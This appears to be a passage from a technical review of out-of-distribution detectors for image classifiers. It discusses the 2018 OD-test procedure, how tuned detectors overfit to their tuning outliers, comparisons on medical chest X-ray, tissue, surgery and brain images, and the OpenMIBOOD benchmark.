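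Training for these results took about 200 minutes on each CIFAR set and almost 19 hours on ImageNet-200 using one GPU, whereas fitting the single Gaussian took under a minute on a laptop.

| Score | Passes through the diffusion network per input |
|---|---|
| Exact likelihood | 200 forward and about 200 backward (50 solver steps with four evaluations each) |
| Prior likelihood | 200 forward |
| Diffusion loss | 100 forward (5 classes, 20 noise samples each) |

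Each pass takes less compute than a pass over an image, because the network processes a short feature vector. But nearest neighbours on the same features had a higher AUROC than all three diffusion scores in all six columns, and needed no second network. Järve and colleagues describe their results as comparable to the leading detectors, which is accurate for CIFAR-10 but overstates how well the likelihoods did on ImageNet-200.

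Results on molecules were more evenly balanced. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) compares a detector based on diffusion paths with distances between the features of GEMS, an existing network for molecular complexes. The diffusion detector did better than a measure of the network's predictive uncertainty, but the feature distances did better than the diffusion detector on some kinds of shift. Like a VAE, the diffusion detector requires no labels.

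## The 2018 three-dataset test of tuned detectors

Several of the detectors described so far have settings, such as ODIN's step size or an autoencoder's code length, that work best when tuned on outliers. Early papers tuned on part of an outlier collection and tested on the rest. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* that this makes a detector look better than it is, because a deployed system will receive outliers from sources that nobody collected.

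A network trained to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from handwritten digits may learn only that digits are pale strokes on a dark background. Testing it on new digits can't expose this shortcut, because they fit the same description, but testing it on a third kind of image can.

### The procedure

Shafaei and colleagues call their procedure OD-test. Take CIFAR-10 as the ID data, handwritten digits as the tuning outliers and TinyImageNet photographs as the test outliers. For the maximum-softmax rule, the test has three steps:

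1. Train a classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images.
2. Mix another 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with equally many digits, and choose the confidence threshold that separates the two groups most accurately.
3. Keep that threshold and apply it to the last 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixed with equally many TinyImageNet photographs. The result is the share of correct decisions.

The outliers are resized to match the ID images, and classes that also appear in the ID data are removed. Random guessing scores 50% because the two groups are the same size.

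The ID datasets were handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel photographs. Each could also serve as outliers for the others, as could a set of letters and two kinds of random noise. Eight outlier sets for each of the six ID sets would make 48 pairs, but Shafaei and colleagues count 46, so two ID sets must have had only seven compatible outlier sets (probably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have nearly the same classes). Choosing one outlier set for tuning and a different one for testing gives 8 × 7 = 56 combinations for four of the ID sets and 7 × 6 = 42 for the other two, or 308 triplets in all. Every detector ran on all 308, which made about 10,000 experiments.

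The detectors differed greatly in how much they could adjust in step 2.

| Detector | What it adjusts on the tuning outliers | Computation per input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | threshold | one forward pass |
| Linear classifier on the logits | one weight per class, threshold | one forward pass |
| ODIN | temperature, step size, threshold | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Nearest neighbours | one weight per neighbour, threshold | a search through the training images |
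| Autoencoder | a central error value, threshold | one pass through the autoencoder |
| Monte Carlo dropout | threshold | seven forward passes |
| Deep ensemble | threshold | one pass through each of five networks |
| PixelCNN++ | threshold | one pass through a second network |
| Direct classifier | every weight in a network | one pass through a second network |

Monte Carlo dropout runs a network on the same input several times, switching off a random half of the activations in some layers each time, and measures how uncertain the average prediction is. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks and measures uncertainty the same way.

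### Results by kind of detector

The direct classifier, a network trained to separate ID data from the tuning outliers, was almost perfect on images from those two datasets. On a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68% with both network designs tested. Accuracy here is the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of outliers caught, so if the network accepted 99% of ID images, it caught only 37% of the outliers from the third dataset.

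ODIN was the best detector on larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. Hsu and colleagues later cited the study as confirmation of ODIN's performance. That is fair to say of its ranking, but Shafaei and colleagues concluded that no detector they tested was ready to use on high-dimensional images.

Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the linear classifier on the logits, and the deep ensemble did worse still, although it requires training five networks. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that training the ensemble on adversarial examples partly explains its result.

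Averaged over all datasets, a single nearest neighbour on raw pixels was more accurate than maximum softmax or the ensemble. Nearest neighbours matched or beat the other detectors on images of 784 numbers, but their accuracy approached chance on larger images. Image size only partly explains this, since they did better on STL-10 than on TinyImageNet, whose images contain fewer than half as many numbers. TinyImageNet's images may be harder because they are more varied, covering 200 classes compared with ten in STL-10.

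Variety in the data also affected the other detectors. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, all the same size, but most detectors were much less accurate on CIFAR-100. Nearest-neighbour detectors that used pixels were the exception.

Nearest-neighbour search gave worse results on the codes of a VAE or a plain autoencoder than on pixels. Those codes are trained for reconstruction, and as the VAE section showed, outliers can have ordinary codes. Shafaei and colleagues suggested that a better embedding might make the neighbour rule work on large images. They did not try the classifier's own features, which later became the usual choice.

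Detection by reconstruction error was nearly perfect when the ID data were handwritten digits, but much less accurate on more complex images. The detector used a two-sided threshold around a central error value, which was more accurate than a plain threshold. Autoencoders trained with binary cross-entropy did better than otherwise identical ones trained with squared error.

The study has no results for GANs, so it doesn't show how well they would have done. Shafaei and colleagues left them out because they could not tell which design choices would be appropriate for a fair test, and because some of the proposed detectors needed too much computation to run.

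### PixelCNN++ as a detector

PixelCNN++, a later version of the PixelCNN likelihood model, was a surprisingly poor detector. Its accuracy was below chance in some settings and below the autoencoder's on every ID dataset.

A detector's accuracy can easily fall below 50% when the model gives outliers higher likelihoods than ID images. For example, if the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and the detector is tuned on random noise, which gets a very low likelihood, the detector learns to reject unlikely images. If the test outliers are simple pictures with high likelihoods, it accepts all of them. If it also rejects 2% of the ID images, its accuracy on equal numbers of ID images and outliers is 49%.

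Shafaei and colleagues suggested that the model's estimates are reliable only near its training data. The later work described in the section on VAEs gives a more specific explanation, which is that many outliers are simple. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, at least for CIFAR-10, where the model reached 2.98 bits per value, close to the 2.92 of the best published PixelCNN++.

PixelCNN++'s developers trained it on eight GPUs for five days to reach that figure, or 960 GPU-hours, using images of 3,072 numbers each. An image in the ResNet-50 example has 49 times as many numbers. Shafaei and colleagues had to shrink TinyImageNet and STL-10 images to a width of 32 pixels before they could train the model on them. Their autoencoder tests suggest that shrinking the images made the task easier, but PixelCNN++ still did poorly.

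### Overfitting to the tuning outliers

The collapse of the direct classifier suggests that detectors with more adjustable settings overfit their tuning outliers more. The other results fit this pattern less well. Having few settings doesn't help if the underlying score is poor, and PixelCNN++ did very badly even though it adjusted only a threshold. The linear classifier on the logits adjusted a weight for every class and still beat two detectors that adjusted only a threshold.

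Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a bad score from a misplaced threshold. Suppose ID images score between 0 and 1, tuning outliers between 9 and 10, and test outliers between 2 and 3. A threshold of 5 separates the tuning data perfectly but misses every test outlier. The score still separates test outliers from ID images, and a threshold set on ID data alone would have worked.

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, repeated the three-dataset test with AUROC, which needs no threshold. The results for ODIN and the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector still varied widely with the outliers used for tuning, so settings other than the threshold were also overfitting to those outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the Mahalanobis detector caught Fashion-MNIST best when tuned on digits or letters, but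 scene photographs or noise were among the best tuning outliers for catching TinyImageNet.

They also found that the cropped TinyImageNet and scene images distributed with ODIN's code had a black frame two pixels wide. With CIFAR-100 and a DenseNet, removing the frame from the TinyImageNet crops lowered ODIN's AUROC from 94.48% to 88.54%. Part of ODIN's early success on cropped images may therefore have come from the frame rather than from unfamiliar content.

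The best evidence on what causes the overfitting comes from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026). Lee and Kang fitted detectors of increasing flexibility to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 network designs. They tested each detector on new images from an outlier set used to fit it, then refitted it on the other outlier sets and tested it on the same images. The table gives average AUROC values.

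| What the detector fits on outliers | ImageNet, seen set | ImageNet, unseen set | CIFAR-100, seen set | CIFAR-100, unseen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| 13 weights on summaries of the class distances | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| 13 weights on random directions in feature space | 69.35% | 58.44% | 75.11% | 54.70% |
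| One weight per feature | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

With one weight per feature, most of the apparent gain disappeared on unseen outliers. On ImageNet, fitting was still about 2.5 points better than no fitting, but on CIFAR-100 it was six points worse. Tuning on outliers can therefore help, but the usual test greatly overstates the gain.

The gap depends on what the detector can learn about individual classes, not on how many weights it has. Lee and Kang replaced the 13 weights on the class distances with networks of up to 540,000 weights, and the gap on ImageNet grew by only 1.61 points. But 13 weights on random feature directions produced a gap of almost 11 points.

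Suppose the distances from an input to the classes bird, cat and truck are 6, 12 and 12 for tuning outliers, and 12, 12 and 6 for test outliers. A detector given the distance to each named class can learn that outliers lie near birds, and it will then fail on the test outliers. Sorting the distances gives 6, 12 and 12 for both groups, so a rule learned from the tuning outliers also works on the test outliers. When Lee and Kang compared the two approaches on ImageNet, using 13 weights in each case, the gap was 2.27 points with sorted distances and 11.45 points with unsorted distances.

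For a linear detector, they derive a formula for the gap:

d′(seen) − d′(unseen) = ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

Here d′ is the separation between ID inputs and outliers in standard deviations, and Δ is the shift from the average ID input to the average test outlier, measured as a Mahalanobis distance. θ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other outlier sets. If the shift has length 3 and the cosine of θ is 0.9, the separation falls from 3 to 2.7 and AUROC from 98% to 97%. If the cosine is 0.4, the separation falls to 1.2 and AUROC to 80%. These values are close to the average cosines Lee and Kang measured, which were 0.91 for detectors that cannot identify individual classes and 0.42 for detectors that can. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured gaps.

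### How far tuning a single setting is safe

Lee and Kang found no loss when they chose one constant on a separate validation set of outliers, as current benchmarks do. However, unsuitable outliers can lead to a poor choice of even a single setting. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports that ODIN can do worse than maximum softmax when its step size is above zero and badly tuned. The best step size also depended on the amount of ID training data, and the paper sets it to zero when no outliers are available.

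Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show the same problem for nearest neighbours on classifier features, where they tuned only k. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the AUROC on iNaturalist was 63.79% when they chose k using random noise as outliers and 85.99% when they used held-out ImageNet classes. Noise is probably too easy to detect to help much in choosing k.

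To use held-out classes, they retrained the classifier without some of its classes, tuned the detector with those classes as outliers, and applied the resulting settings to the original classifier. This needs no outside data, but they had to retrain 50 networks for CIFAR-10. The benefit was most consistent for detectors with more settings. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and handwritten digits as outliers, a detector with seven settings had an AUROC of 51.75% when tuned on noise and 78.71% when tuned on held-out classes. Lee and Kang had less success with this approach on CIFAR-100, where the best value of their constant varied tenfold depending on which classes they held out.

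### Limits of the 2018 study

The largest images in the 2018 study had 27,648 numbers each, less than a fifth as many as those in the ResNet-50 example. Lee and Kang's results suggest that overfitting to tuning outliers also occurs on full-sized images and newer networks, but the ranking of detectors may not hold for other kinds of images and networks.

The study used two classifier designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Maximum softmax and ODIN both did better on average with VGG-16, although ResNet-50 was the more accurate classifier on average. Shafaei and colleagues conclude that a better classifier does not necessarily make a better detector. Their evidence is fairly weak, because they measured classification accuracy on data that included the training images, and nearly all of ResNet-50's advantage came from TinyImageNet. On the other five datasets, the two networks were within 1.3 points of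 each other. Training matters as well as design. Krumpl and colleagues note that detectors' default settings usually suit one standard training recipe, so even settings that worked well in 2018 may need retuning on a newer network.

The test used equal numbers of ID images and outliers, which affects both the results and the thresholds. Shafaei and colleagues chose this balance so that a detector could not score better by guessing the more common group, and they left other proportions to the engineer. In the first section's example of 10 outliers among 10,000 inputs, a detector that correctly classifies 80% of each group would catch 8 outliers and raise 1,998 false alarms. An engineer would need a much stricter threshold, and the 2018 results do not show which detector would be best at that threshold.

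## The 2020 comparison on medical images

Cao and colleagues compared detectors on medical images, using the 2018 code for the detectors that both studies covered. Their findings about which detectors worked best were almost the opposite of those of Shafaei and colleagues.

### Four kinds of medical image

Cao and colleagues ran a separate test for each of four ID datasets, because a hospital's model normally handles only one kind of image. For each dataset they collected unrelated images, wrongly prepared images and images of unseen conditions.

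| ID images | What the classifier predicts | Unrelated | Wrongly prepared | Unseen condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays | 10 findings | common set, bone X-rays | side views, front-to-back views, children | enlarged heart, nodule, mass, collapsed lung |
| Side-view chest X-rays | the same 10 findings | common set, bone X-rays | frontal views, children | the same four |
| Retinal photographs | diabetic eye disease | common set | poor or unusable photographs | images from a glaucoma dataset |
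| Lymph-node slides | cancerous tissue | common set, blood cells | slides of other tissues and stains | none available |

The common set consists of digits, letters, clothing, four collections of everyday photographs and random noise. The slides have no unseen condition, so the study has 11 tests in all. Some category choices are debatable. Hong and colleagues treat children's X-rays as a new group of patients, whereas Cao and colleagues count them as wrongly prepared.

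The data-only detector was nearest neighbours on the images, with 1,000 training images as the reference set. The classifier-only detectors were maximum softmax, a linear classifier on the logits, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, nearest neighbours on features and a binary classifier on features. The auxiliary models were plain autoencoders, VAEs and ALI, which detected outliers by reconstruction error. Another detector used nearest neighbours on an autoencoder's codes.

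Cao and colleagues tuned all the detectors using labelled outliers. For unrelated images, they picked three outlier datasets at random for tuning and tested on the rest. For the other two types, they tuned on one dataset at a time and tested on the others. They repeated each test ten times with newly sampled images, using equal numbers of ID images and outliers.

The results are probably optimistic for two reasons. The retinal tests had only one dataset of wrongly prepared images and one of unseen conditions, so the tuning and test outliers must have come from the same source. Cao and colleagues also tuned the detectors separately for each type of novelty, but a hospital can't know which type the next outlier will be.

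### Results by type of novelty

Many detectors handled unrelated and wrongly prepared images adequately on the X-rays and retinal photographs. On unseen chest conditions, no detector was significantly more accurate than chance with either frontal or side views. When Cao and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's codes in two dimensions, the unrelated and wrongly prepared images formed separate groups, but the unseen conditions mixed with the in-distribution images.

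The source of the images may explain part of this contrast. In the frontal test, the ID images came from the NIH Chest X-ray collection and all the wrongly prepared images came from PadChest, so a detector could succeed by recognising the collection instead of the view. The unseen conditions came from the same collection as the ID images, which removed this shortcut. The shortcut can't explain the whole contrast, though, because many detectors also recognised wrongly prepared images in the side-view test, where both groups came from PadChest.

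The binary classifier on features had the highest average accuracy and the largest average area under the precision-recall curve across all the tests. The Mahalanobis detector was also among the best, and eight nearest neighbours on raw images came surprisingly close. The top three classifier-only detectors were more accurate than every auxiliary-model detector on three of the four ID datasets; the exception was retinal photographs.

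These averages don't show the failure on unseen conditions. A detector with accuracies of 98%, 94% and 50% on the three types of novelty would average 81%, which sounds useful, even though it could not detect a new disease at all. Since every detector was near chance on unseen chest conditions, the ranking on X-rays depends almost entirely on the two easier types.

### Why a binary classifier won

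The binary classifier is a logistic regression on the feature vector z of the existing classifier. It learns one weight per feature and a constant b from ID images and tuning outliers, then computes

P(outlier) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

It flags an input when this probability is above a threshold. At a threshold of 50%, it flags the input when w · z + b is positive.

Shafaei and colleagues also tested the direct binary classifier described above, which averaged only 68% on a third dataset. But they trained a whole network on raw images, whereas the 2020 version leaves the existing network's features unchanged and learns only how to weight them.

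Tuning on several outlier datasets also helps. Suppose one feature responds to curved edges, such as ribs, and another to fine texture. A simple linear rule places the boundary halfway between the average ID image and the average tuning outlier. The table gives w · z + b for the rule tuned on photographs alone and for the rule tuned on photographs, noise and letters.

| Input | Features | Tuned on photographs | Tuned on all three |
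|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (ID) | 4, 1 | −8.5 | −5 |
| Photograph | 3, 5 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Noise | 0, 0 | −8.5 | 6 |
| Letter | 0, 1 | −4.5 | 7 |
| Digit (not used in tuning) | 1, 0 | −9.5 | 3 |

The rule tuned on photographs relies mostly on texture, so it accepts the digit. The other rule has to rely on a feature that all three outlier datasets share, weaker curved edges, so it flags the digit too. This advantage applies only to the tests on unrelated images, because the other two types of test used one tuning dataset at a time.

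Cao and colleagues recommend the binary classifier as the default detector for medical images. Lee and Kang's later results are a reason for caution, because their detector with one weight per feature did much worse on unseen outlier datasets. The recommendation seems reasonable for a hospital that can collect examples of the mistakes it expects, such as side views and X-rays of other body parts, but riskier if the outliers could be of any kind.

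### Other reasons for the reversal

Cao and colleagues searched extensively for good settings for all the detectors, and they attribute the different ranking to the data and tasks. This is plausible for nearest neighbours, because chest X-rays are grey images of the same body part in much the same position, so a new one usually has a close match among 1,000 stored examples. In 2018, nearest neighbours also did well on centred digits but poorly on varied photographs.

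The explanation is less convincing for the binary classifier, since the two studies tested different detectors under that name. The Mahalanobis detector can't have changed rank, because the 2018 study did not include it. These differences between the studies weaken the reversal as evidence about medical images, but it still shows that an engineer can't assume a detector's rank on everyday photographs will hold on X-rays.

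### What the detectors cost

Among the classifier-only detectors, Mahalanobis was slow to set up and to run, largely because the version tested includes the input step. The one-layer form omits that step and needs much less computation. The auxiliary models required extra training before detection could start.

Eight nearest neighbours gave the best balance of time and accuracy, partly because the reference set was small. The table shows both this detector and the binary classifier applied to the ResNet-50 example.

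| Cost item | Binary classifier on features | Eight neighbours among 1,000 raw images |
|---|---|---|
| Setup computing | one pass of the tuning images through the classifier, then a logistic regression | distances from the tuning images to the reference set |
| Run computing | 2,048 multiply-adds | 151 million multiply-adds |
| Storage | 8 KB | 151 MB |
| Extra data | tuning outliers, ideally from several sources | 1,000 training images, and outliers if they set the threshold |
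| Settings to tune | 2,048 weights, a constant and the threshold | number of neighbours and the threshold |

The neighbour search adds about 4% to the classifier's arithmetic, while the binary classifier adds almost nothing and stores no patients' images. Collecting outliers is the most work for the binary classifier, because it can't be trained without them, whereas the neighbour rule can set its threshold from ID data.

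### Whether the auxiliary models had a fair test

The comparison favoured the classifier in several ways. Cao and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, and adapted it to each medical task. Their plain autoencoders and VAEs had 12 layers and started from random weights. *OD test master*, a copy of the study's code, trains the networks with default settings, so the extensive settings search seems to have covered the detectors but not the models they depend on.

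To save computation, Cao and colleagues also shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels for the autoencoders, while the code prepares images at 224 by 224 pixels for other detectors. The smaller images have about one-twelfth as many pixels. A lung nodule 7 pixels wide in the larger image would be only 2 pixels wide in the smaller one, so an autoencoder would have little chance of detecting it.

ImageNet pre-training may have given the classifier a further advantage on unrelated images. The common set includes TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, so the classifier's original weights had already been trained on photographs much like the test outliers.

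However, pre-training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because ALI also started from ImageNet weights and did not clearly improve on the ordinary autoencoders. Cao and colleagues trained ALI only on frontal X-rays, partly because of this weak result and partly because GANs are complicated to train. One dataset is too little evidence to dismiss GANs, and the study can't separate the effects of image size, network design and reconstruction as a training task.

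Gutbrod and colleagues raise other objections, including the choice of outlier datasets and the use of only basic post-hoc detectors.

### Later results on unrelated and wrongly prepared X-rays

Later studies mostly confirm that detecting X-rays of the wrong body part is easy with suitable features. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, tested a chest X-ray classifier on bone X-rays and other non-chest images. Their own detector, in-distribution voting, suits classifiers that can assign several conditions to one image. It has three steps:

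1. Add a "no finding" class for healthy chests, and include some outliers in the training data with every class marked absent.
2. Set a separate threshold for each class.
3. Accept an image if at least one class exceeds its threshold, and flag it otherwise.

Suppose the thresholds for fluid, nodule and "no finding" are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. An image of a chest with a nodule scores 0.05, 0.4 and 0.1, so the detector accepts it because the nodule score is above its threshold. An image of a knee scores 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, so the detector flags it because every score is below its threshold. The "no finding" class is needed because without it, a healthy chest would also score below every threshold.

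The AUROC values for three collections of non-chest X-rays follow. Maximum logit uses the classifier's highest raw class score. Each version of in-distribution voting was trained on 3,088 outliers.

| Detector | Various body parts (IRMA) | Arms and shoulders (MURA) | Hands (Bone Age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 67.5% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 97.3% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
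| Voting, trained with ImageNet photographs | 93.8% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Voting, trained with IRMA X-rays | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Voting, trained with both | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% |

With only photographs as training outliers, voting did much better than maximum logit, even though photographs look nothing like bone X-rays. But the Mahalanobis detector did better than both without any outliers. Adding X-rays of various body parts made voting nearly perfect, including on the two collections it had not trained on. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. With 8,179 hand X-rays as the training outliers, voting had an AUROC of 100% on new hand X-rays but only 71% on the IRMA images.

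Voting adds no computation at run time, but it requires retraining the classifier. Using 3,088 outliers had little effect on how well it recognised chest conditions. When Wollek and colleagues used more outliers than chest X-rays, the average AUROC for those conditions fell by up to three percentage points. An engineer with a finished classifier might therefore try the Mahalanobis score first and consider voting when the classifier needs retraining anyway.

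A smaller test gave a similar result. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* compared several scores on 400 chest X-rays and 400 bone X-rays, and Mahalanobis distance separated the two sets best. Scores based on confidence and energy also did well, so the poor results for maximum logit in the earlier study may not apply to every chest classifier.

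GANs can also be used to detect X-rays taken from the wrong view. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, trained a GAN on frontal X-rays and searched for the latent code that best reproduced each new image, much as AnoGAN does. They then used a statistical test to compare the reproduction with the original. At the best settings, the detector was 97.5% accurate at telling side views from frontal ones, compared with 83% for a simple edge detector.

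However, accuracy fell to 82.5% when the threshold on the reconstruction loss rose from 0.15 to 0.2, so the detector needs careful tuning. Karimi and colleagues compared it only with edge detection and a histogram method. Their result is not a strong reason to train a GAN for this purpose, since many simpler detectors already handled wrong views in the 2020 study.

### Later results on unseen conditions

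Later tests have not all reproduced the failure on unseen chest conditions. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on pairs of conditions from CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, and used other conditions as outliers. They excluded images that showed both known and unknown conditions.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested two other kinds of novelty on the same collection. In one test, the classifier trained on patients without medical devices and the outliers were patients with pacemakers. In the other, it trained on men and the outliers were women. The table combines AUROC values from both papers, and the values from Anthony and Kamnitsas are for a ResNet-18.

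| Outliers | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 67.8% | 84.1% | 58.0% | not tested |
| Fractures or pneumonia | 45.8% | 86.2% | 52.6% | not tested |
| Pacemakers | 58.4% | 66.1% | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| Women | 57.0% | 60.4% | 55.6% | 72.2% |

ODIN detects fractures and pneumonia far better than chance, so unseen conditions can sometimes be detected. All of its gain over maximum softmax came from the input step, because temperature cannot help with two classes. The top probability then depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number leaves the ranking of images unchanged. Setting ODIN's step size to zero to save computation would therefore make it no better than maximum softmax on a two-class classifier.

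It is unclear why ODIN did so well here and not in the 2020 study. The conditions, images and networks all differed, and patients with fractures may differ from the others in age or in how they were X-rayed. ODIN was much weaker on pacemakers and on women, even though Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned it on outliers. Karimi and colleagues quote an earlier AUROC of 46.69% for ODIN on COVID-19 data, against 80.50% for nearest neighbours. The evidence is too mixed to recommend ODIN for new diseases in general.

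The Mahalanobis results depended heavily on the choice of layer. In the ResNet-18, pacemakers were easiest to detect at one depth and women at another. Adding up the scores from all layers except the last gave AUROCs of 71.4% and 70.3%, well above those of the last layer alone. On the everyday photographs covered earlier, by contrast, the multi-layer form usually did worse than the one-layer form. One possible reason is that a pacemaker has distinctive edges and brightness, which a network can discard in its final layers if they don't help it recognise the disease.

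Choosing the best layer requires example outliers, and the layer that works best for one kind of outlier can work poorly for another. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore split the network into four parts, gave each part its own detector, and flagged an image if any detector did. They tuned the thresholds on both kinds of outlier and scored each method by averaging the share of ID images accepted and the share of outliers caught. The four detectors scored 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum of layers. The gain is modest, and each extra detector adds a threshold to tune and more chance of a false alarm.

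### Visible objects that detectors miss

Detectors can miss even an obvious foreign object. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on chest X-rays, skin photographs and industrial images. Most were better at finding an object when its colour or brightness resembled that of the region the classifier relies on. For a skin classifier that examines reddish lesions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

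To rule out other differences between the photographs as the cause, Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the colour charts beside some lesions, keeping their texture. They left out charts that covered more than a tenth of the image, because detectors found those easily whatever their colour.

The suggested cause is that colour changes tend to move features along directions that already vary a lot in the training data. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to deviations in those directions, so even a large colour change may add little to the score. Removing the colour-sensitive directions reduced the problem for several feature-based detectors, but finding those directions required examples of objects in different colours.

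This is a particular concern for detectors that use inner-layer features, whose performance dropped more than that of detectors based on the classifier's confidence. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that feature-based detectors were better at finding outliers, but confidence-based ones were better at finding images that the classifier would mislabel. A feature-based detector can therefore lower the accuracy of the remaining predictions by rejecting unusual images that the classifier labels correctly and keeping ordinary-looking ones that it gets wrong. A hospital may need both kinds of score to catch unfamiliar images and likely mistakes.

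### Recognising unseen conditions

Since no detector worked on unseen chest conditions, Cao and colleagues suggested developing classifiers that generalise to such cases instead of rejecting them. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition with this aim. Entrants had to recognise six conditions without training labels, including goitre, scoliosis and osteopenia (low bone density). The organisers collected 505 X-rays for development and internal testing. They also selected 159 candidates from another collection, and three radiologists independently reviewed each one.

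## OpenMIBOOD: 24 detectors on tissue, surgery and brain images

Gutbrod and colleagues presented OpenMIBOOD at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025. They considered the 2020 comparison too narrow, partly because most of its tests relied on a single outlier dataset. Their benchmark compares 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 datasets from three fields of medicine.

### Three classifiers and their outliers

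Each field has its own ID dataset, its own classifier and its own outliers.

| ID images | What the classifier predicts | Covariate shift | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (MIDOG) | dividing cell, look-alike or neither | other scanners | six other types of cancer, some from dogs | cervical cells, breast cells drawn by needle |
| Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | one of six instruments, or none | medium smoke, heavy smoke | other instruments, bowel surgery, robotic surgery on pigs | bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
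| Brain MRI scans (OASIS-3) | healthy or Alzheimer's disease | another type of MRI scan, another scanner | strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI scans of the heart and abdomen |

The classifiers are a ResNet-50 for tissue (F1 score 82%), a ResNet-18 for surgery (80%) and a three-dimensional network for brain scans (74%). None is especially accurate by F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

To tune the detectors, Gutbrod and colleagues set aside part of every near-OOD dataset and pooled these parts within each field. The tuning and test images come from different slides, patients or operations but from the same collections. This is more lenient than the 2018 test, which always used different collections for tuning and testing, and it should most help detectors with many settings. It gives no such help on the far-OOD and covariate-shifted images, which were not used for tuning.

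### Results on near-OOD images

The ranking uses the average near-OOD AUROC over the three fields. These are the main results.

| Detector | Tissue | Surgery | Brain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Residual | 65.8% | 77.0% | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.2% | 76.5% | 96.2% | 78.6% |
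| Nearest neighbours on features | 61.6% | 55.4% | 97.7% | 71.6% |
| ODIN | 61.4% | 41.8% | 59.5% | 54.2% |
| Maximum softmax | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

Performance differs widely between fields, which the averages don't show. ViM was almost perfect on brain scans but not much better than chance on tissue, where every detector except multi-layer Mahalanobis scored below 66%.

The error rates at a fixed threshold are worse than the AUROC values suggest. The benchmark's FPR95 values must be the share of ID images flagged when a detector catches 95% of the outliers, because they are exact fractions of the number of ID test images (84.06%, for instance, is 211 of 251). The paper describes the measure differently. To catch 95% of near-OOD images, ViM had to flag 84% of the ID tissue images, 55% of the surgical ones and 7% of the brain scans. Maximum softmax had to flag 92% of ID images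 on average.

ODIN's low score on surgery may come partly from the settings searched. The search covered only two step sizes, 0.0014 and 0.0028, and selected a temperature of 1. At that temperature and a step size of zero, ODIN is identical to maximum softmax, which scored eight points higher.

The high scores on brain images don't establish that the detectors recognise disease, because the stroke and tumour scans come from different collections than the ID scans and may also differ in equipment and preparation. When only the scanner changed, ViM's AUROC was 97.6%, about the same as its 98.2% on strokes and 97.0% on tumours. Testing the detectors on healthy brains from those other collections would help separate the effect of disease from that of equipment and preparation.

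### ViM and the residual score

Two of the best detectors rely on directions in feature space in which the training images hardly vary. The residual score has three steps:

1. Find the main directions of variation in the training features.
2. Remove the part of a new feature vector that lies along those directions.
3. Use the length of what remains, the residual, as the detector score.

In the two-dimensional example from the section on VAEs, the data vary widely along the horizontal axis and very little along the vertical one. A point's residual is its vertical distance from the horizontal axis, which is 2 for the outlier (0, 2) and 0 for the outlier (10, 0). The squared residual equals the error of the autoencoder with a one-number code. The residual score is thus a form of reconstruction error on the classifier's features, without a second network to train. Like the autoencoder, it misses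 outliers that lie along the main directions.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds the classifier's confidence. It multiplies the residual r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that the result is about as large as a typical top logit, and treats it as the logit of an extra class for outliers. Apart from a rescaling that leaves the ranking unchanged, the score is

S(x) = α · r(x) − log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

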